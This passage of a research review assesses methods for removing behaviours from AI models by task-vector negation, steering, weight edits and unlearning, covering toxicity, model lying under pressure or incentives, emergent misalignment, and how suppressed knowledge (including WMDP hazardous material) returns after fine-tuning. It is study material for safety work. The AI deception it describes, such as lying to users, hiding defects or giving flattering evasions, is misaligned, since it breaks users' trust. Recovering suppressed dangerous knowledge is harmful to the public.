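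Evidence from language models also supports small edits. In *Model Surgery*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2025) directly changed a small subset of a model's parameters and reported toxicity reductions of up to 90 percent on RealToxicityPrompts and 49 percent on ToxiGen. The models kept their general abilities in common sense, question answering and mathematics. Tests of these abilities are useful controls, but a model could pass all of them and still handle African-American English badly.

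Projecting vectors to remove the part that overlaps with something worth keeping has had mixed results. Hu and colleagues did this for adapters with Ext-Sub, and could subtract more of an anti-expert before the text became incoherent. In the robot experiments, projection didn't make it safe to subtract two skills.

Using examples of the behaviors to keep is the best-supported way to protect them. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, fine-tuning on harmless comments first prevented nearly all of the rise in perplexity. Gradient-Difference, which also used such data, preserved more of the robot's skills than subtraction did. But the examples mainly protect the behaviors they contain. If the harmless comments include little African-American English, or if annotators have wrongly labelled it toxic, fine-tuning on them won't protect the dialect. An engineer would need enough correctly labelled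 examples of the dialect for training, and separate ones for testing the edited model.

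## Deception as a target for subtraction

A model deceives when it says something it represents as false. When a model makes an error, it also says something false, but it represents the statement as true or has no information either way. If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia, the answer alone doesn't show whether the model deceived or made an error.

Researchers therefore compare the answer with what the same model says when it has no reason to lie. In *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026) first ask each question plainly and discard those the model gets wrong. They then count an answer as a lie if it contradicts the model's answer to the plain question. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish hallucination, a false answer given without any reason to lie,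 from lying, a false answer to a question the model can answer correctly.

The definition does not cover a car seller who leaves out a known defect, because the seller says nothing false, but several studies count such omissions as deception.

Whether an answer is deceptive depends on context much more than whether it is toxic. If a travel assistant gives "Sydney" as Australia's capital, the answer is a lie if the model has the right answer and an error if it doesn't. The same answer is legitimate in a game that asks for wrong answers. Removing deception also differs from removing unwanted knowledge, because an honest model needs the fact that the lie conceals, and deleting that fact would only make the model mistaken instead of deceptive.

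No fixed set of words marks a lie either. In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) built five settings where a model can gain by deceiving but nobody asks it to, including a card game, a commission-based investment adviser and a used-car sale. Classifiers that used wording to predict when a model would commit to deceiving transferred poorly to settings they hadn't trained on.

The researchers also cut off the models' written reasoning after a given sentence and sampled 50 continuations. In 16 to 58 percent of deceptive cases, depending on the model, a single sentence raised the share of deceptive continuations by more than 30 percentage points. The first such sentence came, on average, 57 to 67 percent of the way through the reasoning. A model can therefore turn towards a lie well before it makes the false statement, in words that are harmless on their own.

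The case for subtracting deception rests on three premises:

1. The training examples isolate deception from things that accompany it, such as obeying orders or being wrong.
2. The direction obtained from these examples causes the lie and doesn't merely mark it.
3. Reversing the direction produces honesty, and not silence, evasion or blindness to context.

### Finding examples of lying and nothing else

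Training a model on false answers may teach it to be wrong rather than to lie. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) built both kinds of model from GPT-2. One learned correct answers, plus wrong answers for prompts with a trigger word. The other, a "naive liar", learned only the wrong answers.

Nyoma then measured how varied the models' activations were, using the share of their singular values outside the top eight. In the smaller GPT-2, this share was 0.165 for triggered lies, 0.077 for the naive liar's identical wrong answers and 0.076 for honest answers. If the difference comes from lying, an anti-expert trained only on wrong answers may capture little of what distinguishes a lie from a wrong answer.

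But the trigger word appeared only in the prompts for lies. A prompt of ten tokens has at most ten singular values, so one or two extra tokens can raise the share outside the top eight. Nyoma later matched prompt lengths on another model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, by padding the honest prompts with repeated filler, and a gap remained (0.238 against 0.179). Repeated filler probably adds less variety than real words, so this control is imperfect.

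Instructions to lie cause a similar problem. Suppose a model lies 95 percent of the time when told to deceive and 5 percent of the time when told to be honest. If the dataset contains equal numbers of responses to each instruction, a probe that detects only the instruction will still classify responses as lies or non-lies with 95 percent accuracy. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a control in which the responses stated no answer, so none could be a lie. Probes could still distinguish the two instructions.

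Lies that a model is instructed to tell have something in common with those it tells spontaneously. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared the two in Llama-3.1-70B. The cosine between their directions was 0.52 for fabrications and 0.44 for omissions, against about 0.01 by chance. But a classifier trained on instructed examples to recognize fabrication, omission and honesty identified only 16 percent of the spontaneous fabrications. An anti-expert trained on instructed lies might similarly miss many of the lies that matter in use.

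*Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) collects cleaner examples by asking a model the same question with and without pressure to deceive, and keeping the question only if the model tells the truth without the pressure and lies with it. This filter rules out ignorance as the explanation for the false answers. With a system prompt that made pleasing the user the goal, 18 percent of 7,268 candidates qualified on one model and 37 percent on another. The paired answers still differ in context as well as honesty, so subtracting one from the other could remove the model's response to the context along with the lie.

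### Directions that mark a lie and directions that cause it

Nyoma's best-known result is that deception in small models is easy to detect but not to reverse. Probes trained on lies in one model detected lies in models from other families with an average AUC of 0.93, where AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random lie above a random honest answer. Nyoma then took the average difference between Qwen2.5-1.5B's activations on lies and on honest answers, and subtracted it while the model was lying. This didn't restore the truth in any of 8 cases, and adding it while the model was answering honestly didn't produce a plausible lie in any of 8 cases.

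Eight cases is a small sample. A method that restored the truth three times in ten would still fail in all eight about 6 percent of the time. The model was also small, with 1.5 billion parameters, and the experiment edited activations, not logits or weights.

The two results also involve different quantities, although Nyoma describes them as one direction. The probes with an AUC of 0.93 used each activation's similarity to the activations for 48 reference prompts, while the subtraction used the raw difference between activations. The AUC is also fragile. When Nyoma matched prompt lengths with filler, the transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly zero, possibly because the filler disturbed Phi-3. In another experiment in the same paper, steering GPT-2 towards honesty raised its correct answers from 7.7 to 10.0 out of 20, so steering did not fail completely.

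Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, give stronger evidence that a good detector can pick out the wrong thing to subtract. They told Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly and used a sparse autoencoder to split its activations into 16,384 features. Only about 12 percent of the features that a truth probe weighted most were also among those that most affected the model's answer.

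Subtracting features on both lists flipped 13 to 27 percent of answers, depending on how many the researchers removed. Subtracting features that only the probe relied on flipped 6 percent, and subtracting random ones flipped 1 percent. Even subtracting the effective features didn't restore honesty. In a sample of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way, while accuracy did not rise above its original 40 percent.

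Other steering experiments did reduce lying:

- Huan and colleagues raised Llama-3.1-8B's honesty under orders to lie from 20 to 60 percent. Its MMLU score fell only from 61.3 to 59.7 percent.
- Luikham lowered Llama-3.1-70B's average score for spontaneous omission from 49.7 to 17.4 out of 100, using a direction from instructed lies.
- *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that three steering methods raised Llama-3.3-70B's honesty on MASK, a benchmark of lying under pressure, from 53.6 percent to between 75.5 and 81.2 percent.

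In Luikham's control experiment, subtracting the direction for instructed fabrication turned 97 percent of spontaneous fabrications into honest answers, but random directions of the same strength did so for 35 percent on average. Almost any disturbance seems to turn some lies into honest answers, so a study needs to compare its direction with random ones to show that the choice of direction matters.

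The results also help explain why Nyoma could detect lies so well but failed to correct them. Luikham's most effective steering directions came from the last token of the prompt, where a probe trained on spontaneous deception was right only 53 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. A direction that controls lying can therefore come from a position where a probe detects almost nothing, so the best detector may be a poor guide to what to subtract.

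Effects can also differ between situations. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), the most negative steering strength lowered the rate of lying from 35 to 10 percent in one story but raised it from 70 to 90 percent in another. With 20 samples for each, either change could be partly chance. The steering direction also came from reward hacking rather than lying.

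### Weakening four percent of the weights

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues edit the weights without training a second model. They ask for false answers and then for true answers to the same 25 questions, or use a similar set of true and false statements. For each input channel of a weight matrix, they measure the average activity n under both requests and compute

c = 0.27 · n_false − 0.73 · n_true

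This contrast is positive only if the channel is at least about 2.7 times as active when the model has to answer falsely. Each weight's score is the contrast multiplied by the weight's absolute value. The method selects the highest-scoring 4 percent of weights in each matrix and multiplies them by 1 − λ. A selected weight of 0.20 becomes 0.05 at λ = 0.75, zero at λ = 1, and −0.05 at λ = 1.25.

This method subtracts a fraction of the model's own weights instead of a task vector, so it isn't negation.

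The researchers tested five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on LIARS' BENCH, where a system prompt instructs the model to deceive the user about a fact, and on AI Liar, a set of general-knowledge questions with instructions to lie. The table gives the models' average honest rates. An answer counts as honest only if it matches the answer the unedited model gave when asked plainly, so a refusal doesn't count.

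| | LIARS' BENCH | AI Liar |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 63.0% | 54.5% |
| System prompt demanding honesty | 77.4% | 53.8% |
| Activation steering | 78.7% | 74.8% |
| Earlier weight-selection method | 76.6% | 72.3% |
| Weight edit | 84.9% | 79.4% |

The weight edit came first on both benchmarks for every model, though its lead was within noise for two of the five models. The reported averages differ slightly from those calculated from the paper's results for individual models, but the weight edit leads in both. On LIARS' BENCH, the individual results average 87.2 percent for the weight edit, 78.1 for steering and 78.4 for the honesty prompt.

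The selected weights plausibly have a causal role, because multiplying them by four had the opposite effect to the edit, making Llama-3.1-8B lie about 12 percentage points more often. But they seem to help the model obey certain orders rather than lie in general. A version of the edit built from requests for sexist answers, which included no lies, also made Llama more honest when ordered to lie. The version built from explicit instructions to lie cut lying by 13.5 points, less than the versions built from requests for fiction (22.2 points) or for honest mistakes (18.3 points).

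The edit's side effects fit this explanation. On four models, it lowered compliance with legitimate requests for false statements by 8 to 29 points, mostly because the models corrected the facts instead. It had no effect on lying that was prompted by incentives rather than orders. In multi-turn conversations, it made Llama and a Qwen model much more honest, but made Phi-4-mini and Falcon3 slightly less honest. The method's results are therefore good evidence that changing weights can reduce obedience to orders to lie, but weaker evidence about deception as a whole.

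### What replaces the lie

Making a lie unlikely doesn't determine what the model will say instead. In *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026), the honest rate peaked at a steering strength of 2.0. Raising the strength to 2.5 reduced dishonesty further, but more of the agent's runs ended in an invalid outcome. The higher strength would therefore look better in a test that counted only lies.

Tang and Khanna examined the replacement more closely in two reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, R1 (a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1) and QwQ. They first applied negative preference optimization to the models' own past lies. This cut deception from 50.4 to 25.0 percent on R1 and from 66.6 to 2.5 percent on QwQ, though part of QwQ's drop came from evasion. In 20 of 25 flagged answers they checked, the model dropped the false claim but kept flattering the user about how close the guess was.

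Another method, counterfactual distillation, trains the model to respond under pressure exactly as it would without the pressure. This nearly eliminated deception, but it left the models acting as if the context were absent:

| | R1 before | R1 after | QwQ before | QwQ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers | 50.4% | 2.5% | 66.6% | 0.7% |
| Secrets kept, out of 30 | 28 | 2 | 27 | 2 |
| Harmless system instructions obeyed | 82.4% | 54.8% | 94.2% | 74.8% |
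| Reasoning under pressure that mentions the user | 91% | 14% | 99.8% | 34% |

The secrets included surprises that a friend had asked the model not to reveal. Scores on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, hardly changed, because those questions have no system prompt for the model to ignore. Controls for an edit against deception therefore have to include harmless tasks that also use a system prompt.

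Tang and Khanna largely solved the problem with a method called PACT. It adds a sentence to the model's reasoning in which the model acknowledges the pressure and declines to follow it, and trains the model on ordinary system instructions. Both additions were necessary. Deception fell to 2.5 percent on R1, which kept 25 of the 30 secrets, and to 1.0 percent on QwQ, which kept 28.

All the methods in the main comparison fine-tune the model, and none uses negation or subtracts logits. The results still point to a likely danger for subtraction, because a task vector learned from lies under pressure would also contain the tendency to follow the prompt that applied the pressure. PACT's training on ordinary instructions resembles the expert in DExperts, and subtraction might need an expert that follows harmless prompts but refuses to lie.

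### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code or reckless medical advice, can make it misbehave on unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It differs from deception, since a model that openly recommends a crime isn't lying, but researchers can use it to test whether arithmetic on weights can remove a broad disposition when they have the update that caused it.

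In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for such a disposition in Qwen2.5-14B. He compared the model's activations on the same text under prompts that described the speaker as reckless or careful. When he added the resulting directions to the untouched model's activations, up to 45.4 percent of its answers became misaligned.

In three misaligned models, subtracting the part of the weight update that corresponded to a direction with a strong effect on activations did not reduce broad misalignment. That part made up only 0.3 percent of the total weight change. The result shows that such a direction can be a poor guide to which weights to change, but it doesn't show that subtracting a larger part would fail.

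Removing the directions from the activations of an already misaligned model eliminated about a third of the misbehavior. Removing them throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of misbehavior from 27.7 percent to zero, but the model also no longer showed the narrow behavior it had been trained on. Nadaf also cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt on a 7-billion-parameter model, in which steering away from a similar direction during training raised misalignment from 24 to 51 percent. They suggest that training compensated for the steering. The experiment used only one run per condition, but it is a warning that subtracting a direction and removing it can have opposite effects.

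In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) mixed the LoRA update of a misaligned model with that of a harmless one, which amounts to subtracting part of the bad update and adding part of a good one. When mixed in equal shares, a Qwen model trained on bad medical advice kept only 1 percent of its broad misalignment, whereas a proportional response would have left 50 percent. Mixtures of two misaligned models retained 83 to 96 percent of the misalignment predicted from the two parents' rates.

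The broad misbehavior also disappeared before the narrow misbehavior. With a 40 percent share for the harmless update, the Qwen model kept 10 percent of its misalignment on general questions but 37 percent on medical ones. An engineer who tested only general questions could conclude that the arithmetic had worked while the model still gave dangerous medical advice. These experiments start from a known harmful update, and subtracting all of it would restore the earlier model. But a tendency to deceive that arose during pretraining or ordinary alignment training has no separate update to subtract.

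### Missing tests on logits and task vectors

Work that contrasts logits has mostly targeted errors rather than deception. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a method that subtracts the logits of a hallucination-prone model to strengthen facts the base model already has. Gains from such methods may not come from the subtraction. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) points out that the plausibility mask alone makes sampling more like greedy decoding, and treats the resulting improvements as spurious.

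Deception adds a difficulty that toxicity doesn't have, because an anti-expert can lie reliably only about what it knows. Suppose a base model under pressure to lie favors "Sydney" as Australia's capital, and α = 1:

| | "Sydney" | "Canberra" | "Melbourne" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base logit | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Base probability | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Logit of an anti-expert that knows the capital | 2 | 0 | 2 |
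| Probability after subtracting it | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.01 |
| Logit of an anti-expert that takes Sydney for the capital | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Probability after subtracting it | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

If a base model lies that Australia's capital is Sydney, subtracting the logits of an anti-expert trained to lie can correct this lie when the anti-expert knows the capital is Canberra, because it then avoids "Canberra". But if the anti-expert believes the capital is Sydney, it avoids "Sydney" when it lies, and subtracting its logits makes the base model's lie more likely. Small anti-experts worked well against insults, but an anti-expert against lies would need to know nearly as much as the base model.

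Using the base model itself avoids this problem but creates another. Let z_pressure be its logits with the system prompt that encourages lying and z_plain its logits without that prompt. Taking the plain version as the expert and the pressured one as the anti-expert gives

z = z_pressure + α · (z_plain − z_pressure)

At α = 1 this is z_plain. That removes the lie, but it also removes the effect of every legitimate instruction in the system prompt, which is the same insensitivity to context that Tang and Khanna found. At α = 0.5, half of the prompt's effect on the logits remains, whether harmful or useful.

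Ilharco and colleagues tested task vector negation on toxicity and image recognition, but not on lying. In the closest experiment, Hu and colleagues subtracted an adapter trained on untruthful answers. This slightly improved the model's TruthfulQA score, but the model could have made fewer errors without becoming any less deceptive.

None of these experiments trains a model to deceive and then subtracts either its logits or its task vector. Tang and Khanna's question pairs could supply the data for such a test. The anti-expert would train on lies the model told under pressure, and the expert would train on the model's honest answers under the same pressure. The test would have to count lies and also check whether the edited model gives the true answer, still answers correctly without pressure, and can still keep a secret.

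## Recovery after further fine-tuning

Anyone who has the task vector τ can undo its subtraction, even if the unwanted behavior no longer appears in tests. The edited weights are θ_new = θ_base − λτ, so adding λτ restores θ_base, apart from rounding errors.

Someone who downloads the edited model doesn't have τ but can make something like it. The engineer got τ by fine-tuning on examples of the behavior, and doing the same to the edited model will tend to move its weights back toward their values before the edit. The practical question is how much training this takes.

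Someone with the base model's weights can undo subtraction on the logits even more easily, by leaving it out. Undoing it is harder for a customer who can fine-tune the base model through an online service while the operator keeps subtracting. But the auxiliary models don't change, so in a given context they lower a token's logit by a fixed amount, and fine-tuning can raise the base logit by just as much.

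### A test that needs a comparison

In a relearning test, researchers fine-tune the edited model briefly and measure how often the behavior appears during training. Suppose the model answers 80 percent of the questions about facts the edit was meant to remove after 200 steps. If a model that never learned those facts needs 2,000 steps to reach 80 percent, the edited model must have kept something that helps it relearn them. If the other model also needs 200 steps, the facts were easy to learn.

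The evidence is stronger still if the facts return without appearing in the new training data.

The fine-tuning procedure can distort measured recovery. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) reexamined the BLUR benchmark, in which forgotten text had returned most readily after training on related topics. BLUR fixed the number of passes through each dataset, so larger datasets got more training steps. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so the result depended on when training stopped. When the researchers gave every dataset the same number of steps and took the highest score along the way, most of the advantage of related topics disappeared. Lee and colleagues similarly run each attack at several learning rates and report the worst case, which is sensible because an attacker would also keep the best result.

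### A robot relearns to open a drawer

Wang and colleagues tested relearning on one skill from their robot audit, opening the middle drawer. They fine-tuned the edited robot model, the unedited model and a model that had never had the skill on that task. The table shows successes out of 20 attempts.

| Fine-tuning steps | 0 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill subtracted | 0% | 85% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
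| Never had the skill | 0% | 0% | 100% | 95% | 80% |
| Unedited | 100% | 100% | 85% | 100% | 95% |

After 250 steps, the edited model opened the drawer in 17 of 20 attempts and the comparison model in none, a difference far too large to be chance. By 500 steps the difference was gone. Wang and colleagues write that the edited model recovered the skill "far faster" than a model could learn it from scratch, but how much faster is uncertain. They tested only every 250 steps at first, so the comparison model may have learned the skill just after step 250 or just before step 500.

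Some of the edited model's head start probably also came from its general ability to control the arm, since it could still perform many of the other tasks. Wang and colleagues define the model that never had the skill as the common starting point from which they trained an expert for each of the ten skills. That model therefore lacked the other nine skills too, and had to learn to control the arm in this simulation as well as to open a drawer.

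The retrained model from the same audit, which had learned every skill except the drawer skill, would have been a better comparison. Fine-tuning it on the drawer skill would show how much of the head start came from leftover knowledge of that skill itself.

The test covered one skill and one training run, and Wang and colleagues say only that the result is "consistent with" masking. The test is still the most direct evidence that a skill can remain easy to recover after negation.

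### Erasing a clause from a logic network

Researchers can examine the weights of small networks as well as their behavior. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, trained two-layer networks on logical formulas. Each formula is made of clauses, such as "x₆, x₁₅, x₁₁ and x₁₀ are all true", and each clause stands for one piece of knowledge. The network receives a list of true and false values and has to determine whether at least one clause is satisfied. The first-layer weights mirror the clauses, so researchers can see where the network stores each one.

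The researchers erased a clause by negation at λ = 1, by gradient ascent, or by distillation into a new network with random weights using only data about the other clauses. They chose settings at which the network no longer recognized the target clause but still recognized the others. Then they fine-tuned each network for up to 60 epochs (passes through the data) and recorded when it again recognized 80 percent of the target clause's cases. The table shows the median number of epochs among the runs that reached that threshold.

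| Method of erasure | Fine-tuned on the target clause | On the other clauses | On all clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 10 | 14 (17% never recovered) | 10 |
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 37 (54% never recovered) | 9 |
| Distillation into a new network | 17 | never recovered | never recovered |

After negation, the network relearned a clause almost as quickly from data about other clauses as from data about the clause itself. When the clauses shared some variables, it relearned the clause even faster, in 5 epochs of training on the target clause or 6 on the others, and every run succeeded. Negation also hardly changed the weights for the clause. The cosine distance between the original and edited weights (0 means the same direction, 1 means unrelated) was 0.004 for the neurons that detect clauses and 0.017 for those that suppress false alarms. Both distances were about 1 for the distilled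 network.

Kodama and colleagues don't include a network trained from the start without the target clause. The distilled network is the closest substitute, because its weights started out random and its training data left the clause out. It needed 17 epochs to learn the clause from examples of it, while the negated network needed 10, a modest head start. The difference is much clearer with the other two kinds of data, from which the distilled network never learned the clause.

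Part of the recovery could also be an artifact of the threshold, which is based on how many satisfied clauses the network recognizes and ignores false alarms. A network that began to answer "true" to almost everything would count as recovered. The researchers also measured false alarms, but their recovery times don't take these into account.

### Did recovery retrace the edit?

To find out how the clause came back, Kodama and colleagues compared the weight change that would undo the edit with the weight change that fine-tuning made. For each neuron and each clause, they calculated the parallel fraction, which is how much of the second change's length lies along the line of the first.

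Suppose the edit lowered four weights by 0.10 each, and fine-tuning then raised them by 0.05, 0.05, 0.06 and 0.04. The parallel fraction is 0.99, so fine-tuning moved the weights almost straight back toward their original values, though only about halfway. For changes in random directions, the parallel fraction would average about 0.42 with four weights and 0.29 with eight.

After negation and fine-tuning on other clauses, the parallel fraction for the target clause was between 0.99 and 1.00. Kodama and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning tends to restore the original weights and that random drift doesn't explain the recovery well.

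The result rules out random drift, but it is weak evidence that stored knowledge of the target guided the recovery, because the clauses that nobody tried to erase had parallel fractions nearly as high, at 0.98 and 0.99. Negation may have shifted the weights of those clauses too, and fine-tuning may have reversed that shift. A less interesting explanation is that negation lowered most weights together, so the network answered "true" less often, and fine-tuning on almost any satisfied clauses raised them again. Every clause would then have a parallel fraction near 1, however much knowledge of the target remained in the network.

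The measure also ignores sign, so a move further in the direction of the edit would score as high as a move back. A move back is more likely, since the network recognized the clause again.

The evidence is somewhat better for gradient ascent. When the researchers fine-tuned those networks on the original data, the target clause scored 0.90 to 0.98 and the other clauses only 0.73 to 0.75. When they used only data about other clauses, this difference also almost disappeared.

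### Language models after other kinds of unlearning

There is much more evidence on language models, but it comes from methods that train the model to forget, not from subtraction. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) used gradient ascent to carry out 100 successive requests for Yi-6B to forget scientific abstracts and computer code. Accuracy on this material fell from 78.9 to 9.1 percent, but fine-tuning on the same material raised it to 80.0 percent.

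This near-complete recovery reveals less about the forgotten material than it seems to. Unlearning had also reduced accuracy on the material the model was meant to keep, from 65.5 to 6.2 percent, and fine-tuning restored it to 65.0 percent. Much of what came back must therefore have been general ability. Xu and colleagues didn't run the same fine-tuning on a model that had never seen the abstracts and code.

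A related experiment has the same difficulty. At a slightly higher learning rate, gradient ascent reduced accuracy on the material to forget to zero, and the researchers then varied the data used for recovery:

| Amount of data, relative to the forgotten material | Forgotten material | Material to keep | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
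| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

Fine-tuning on unrelated text restored accuracy to 65.7 percent, although that text contained none of the forgotten material. Either the model had kept most of what it seemed to have lost, or it had only regained the ability to write, which is enough to predict much of any abstract or program correctly. Distinguishing these explanations would require a comparison with a retrained model. The first column does show that recovery is easy for someone who has a tenth of the original data.

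The experiment also shows that tests without fine-tuning can underestimate how much accuracy is recoverable. Xu and colleagues tried paraphrasing the questions, adding a jailbreak prompt, putting five worked examples in the prompt, and compressing the weights to 4 bits. None of these raised accuracy above 0.03 percent, while fine-tuning raised it to 78.2 percent.

Yoon and colleagues have cleaner evidence of hidden knowledge, because their best recovery data didn't contain the answers. They made Llama 2 7B forget 10 of TOFU's fictitious authors, then tested whether it could give those authors' full names. One set of recovery data contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other contained requests for full names in the same form as the test, but for different authors.

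Fine-tuning on questions about other authors brought the forgotten names back much more effectively than fine-tuning on questions about the forgotten authors, even though the latter questions contained the names. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, for example, questions about other authors restored the names after a few steps of fine-tuning, while questions about the forgotten authors restored none, even after a lot more training. A model that had never learned a name could hardly produce it in full after reading only about other people, so the names must have stayed in the weights.

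Yoon and colleagues attribute this to sentence form. The questions about other authors were more similar to the test questions (0.45, where 1 means identical text) than the questions about the same authors were (0.23). Unlearning seems to have suppressed a kind of answer more than it erased the facts, and fine-tuning on harmless examples of that kind of answer restored it. Paraphrasing the material in many ways before unlearning made the recovery much weaker.

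The study covers the fine-tuning methods gradient ascent, negative preference optimization and SCRUB. Subtraction could have the same problem if an anti-expert learned its target from very similar sentences. Varied training sentences might then help, as paraphrases did for ULD, but ULD's results concern forgetting, not relearning.

### A ruined model also relearns little

Slow recovery in a relearning test can mean either that the unwanted material was removed or that the model is broken. When Xu and colleagues used gradient ascent at a much higher learning rate, accuracy on the forgotten material fell to zero. Fine-tuning then raised it to only 2.1 percent, and raised accuracy on the material to keep to only 1.8 percent. The model was too damaged to relearn either with the amount of training it received.

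Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, found the same pattern across 11 unlearning methods, none of which was subtraction. They applied each method to Llama 3.1 8B to suppress the dangerous knowledge that WMDP tests, then gave every edited model the same amount of fine-tuning.

| State of the model after the edit | Accuracy regained, in percentage points |
|---|---|
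| Hardly changed | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| Changed but still working | 5.9 to 30.2 |
| Badly damaged in general | 0.0 to 1.2 |

Models regained little accuracy if they had hardly changed and so had little to regain, or if they were so badly damaged that they no longer worked. Ranking models by how little accuracy they regained would put both groups ahead of every model that the edit affected but left usable.

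Negation can also ruin a model's other abilities. At λ = 1.5, the edited robot failed at every skill, and weight negation reduced the language model Zephyr to chance accuracy on both WMDP and MMLU. Either model might resist relearning because the edit damaged it generally, not because it removed the unwanted behavior. A relearning test should therefore report performance on the control tasks and, ideally, check that the edited model can still learn something new at a normal speed.

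### Edits that recover more slowly

Some edits do last longer without ruining the model. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied the activations of Llama 3.1 8B on material it was meant to forget. A few directions accounted for most of the variation in these activations. Unlearning by gradient ascent changed the activations mainly along these directions. Relearning often reversed more than 90 percent of the change along them, but much less of the change along the minor directions.

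Under a straight-line approximation, they derive the share of the change that relearning reverses along direction k:

share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c · σₖ² · T)

Here σₖ² is the variance of the activations along that direction, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. If c · T is 3, relearning reverses 95 percent of the change along a direction with variance 1, but only 3 percent along one with variance 0.01.

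Xiao and colleagues therefore excluded the dominant directions when calculating the unlearning loss, a method they call Minor Component Unlearning (MCU). They combined it with an earlier method, CIR, which removes dominant directions from the gradients. They then fine-tuned each model on 80 percent of the forgotten material and measured accuracy on the remaining 20 percent. The table gives results for WMDP's cybersecurity questions. MLP Breaking, like RMU, disrupts the model's activations.

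| | Before relearning | After relearning | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 57.6% | – | 65.1% |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| RMU with MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% | 49.3% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

The last model regained only 5.7 points and kept nearly all its general knowledge, so damage to the model doesn't explain its resistance to relearning. Most of the improvement came from CIR, and MCU did little without it. Without a comparison to a model that never had the knowledge, it's unclear how close 31.6 percent is to the best possible result.

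These experiments didn't include negation, but the theory gives some reason to expect that further fine-tuning would quickly restore behavior removed this way. Since gradient ascent reverses ordinary fine-tuning, a task vector probably also acts mainly along dominant directions, where relearning is fastest.

Xu and colleagues found another case of slow recovery with WAGLE, which restricts unlearning to the most influential weights. Unlearning reduced accuracy on the forgotten material from 78.9 to 27.8 percent, and fine-tuning on unrelated text raised it only to 31.5 percent. But accuracy on the material the model was supposed to retain had also fallen, from 65.5 to 51.4 percent, and an attacker with some of the forgotten material would have a better chance of restoring the rest. The researchers call this forgetting only "seemingly irreversible".

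### Distillation into a network that never had the behavior

The best-supported way to remove a behavior lastingly is to train a new network instead of keeping the old weights. In an experiment on removing Korean, Lee and colleagues trained a fresh network on the outputs of a clean model, and it later learned Korean about as slowly as the clean model did. In practice, unlearning is needed only when no clean model is available, so they also tested whether an ordinary unlearned model could serve as the teacher.

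"Distillation Robustifies Unlearning" used three unlearning methods on small models to suppress either Korean or multiplication and division. It then distilled each unlearned model into a randomly initialized network with the same architecture. The new networks relearned the suppressed ability much more slowly than the original unlearned models, and in some cases about as slowly as a model whose training data had never included it.

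Distillation works because the student learns only from the teacher's output probabilities. Knowledge that remains in the teacher's weights but no longer affects its outputs on the training text therefore cannot reach the student. The logic network results fit this explanation, since the distilled student never recovered the clause from data about the other clauses.

Any unwanted ability that still shows in the teacher's outputs can pass to the student during distillation, so the teacher has to be unlearned well first. In the arithmetic experiment, one unlearning method cut accuracy on multiplication and division to 1.3 percent and left accuracy on addition and subtraction at 80 percent. With RMU, the figures were 6.8 and 62 percent, and the student distilled from that model resisted relearning less well.

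Suppressing an answer too strongly could also pass information to a student model. If a subtraction makes the true answer much less likely than the wrong alternatives, as in Kaleem's experiments on birthplaces, a student that copies these probabilities learns which answer to avoid. The student may then still encode the fact through the low probability it gives the true answer. Lee and colleagues didn't test this, but it is another reason to match a retrained model's probabilities instead of making the true answer as unlikely as possible.

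Training a new network from scratch is expensive. Lee and colleagues reduce the cost with a method called UNDO, which only partly destroys the old weights before distillation:

θ_start = (1 − m) · θ_unlearned + m · s · N

Here N is random noise, s scales it, and m sets how much of the old model to discard. At m = 0 the student starts from the unlearned model, and at m = s = 1 it starts from random weights. A higher m slowed relearning but required more training to repair the damage. For Korean, m = 0.2 helped noticeably, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55.

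At its strongest, UNDO matched the resistance of a model trained on filtered data while using 60 to 80 percent as many training steps. Each distillation step also has to run the teacher, which by the usual estimate adds about a third to the compute per step and brings UNDO's total to between 80 and 107 percent of the compute used with filtered data. UNDO saves more labelling than compute. Filtering requires someone to check all the training data for the unwanted behavior, while the unlearning step needed labels for only 0.01 percent of it.

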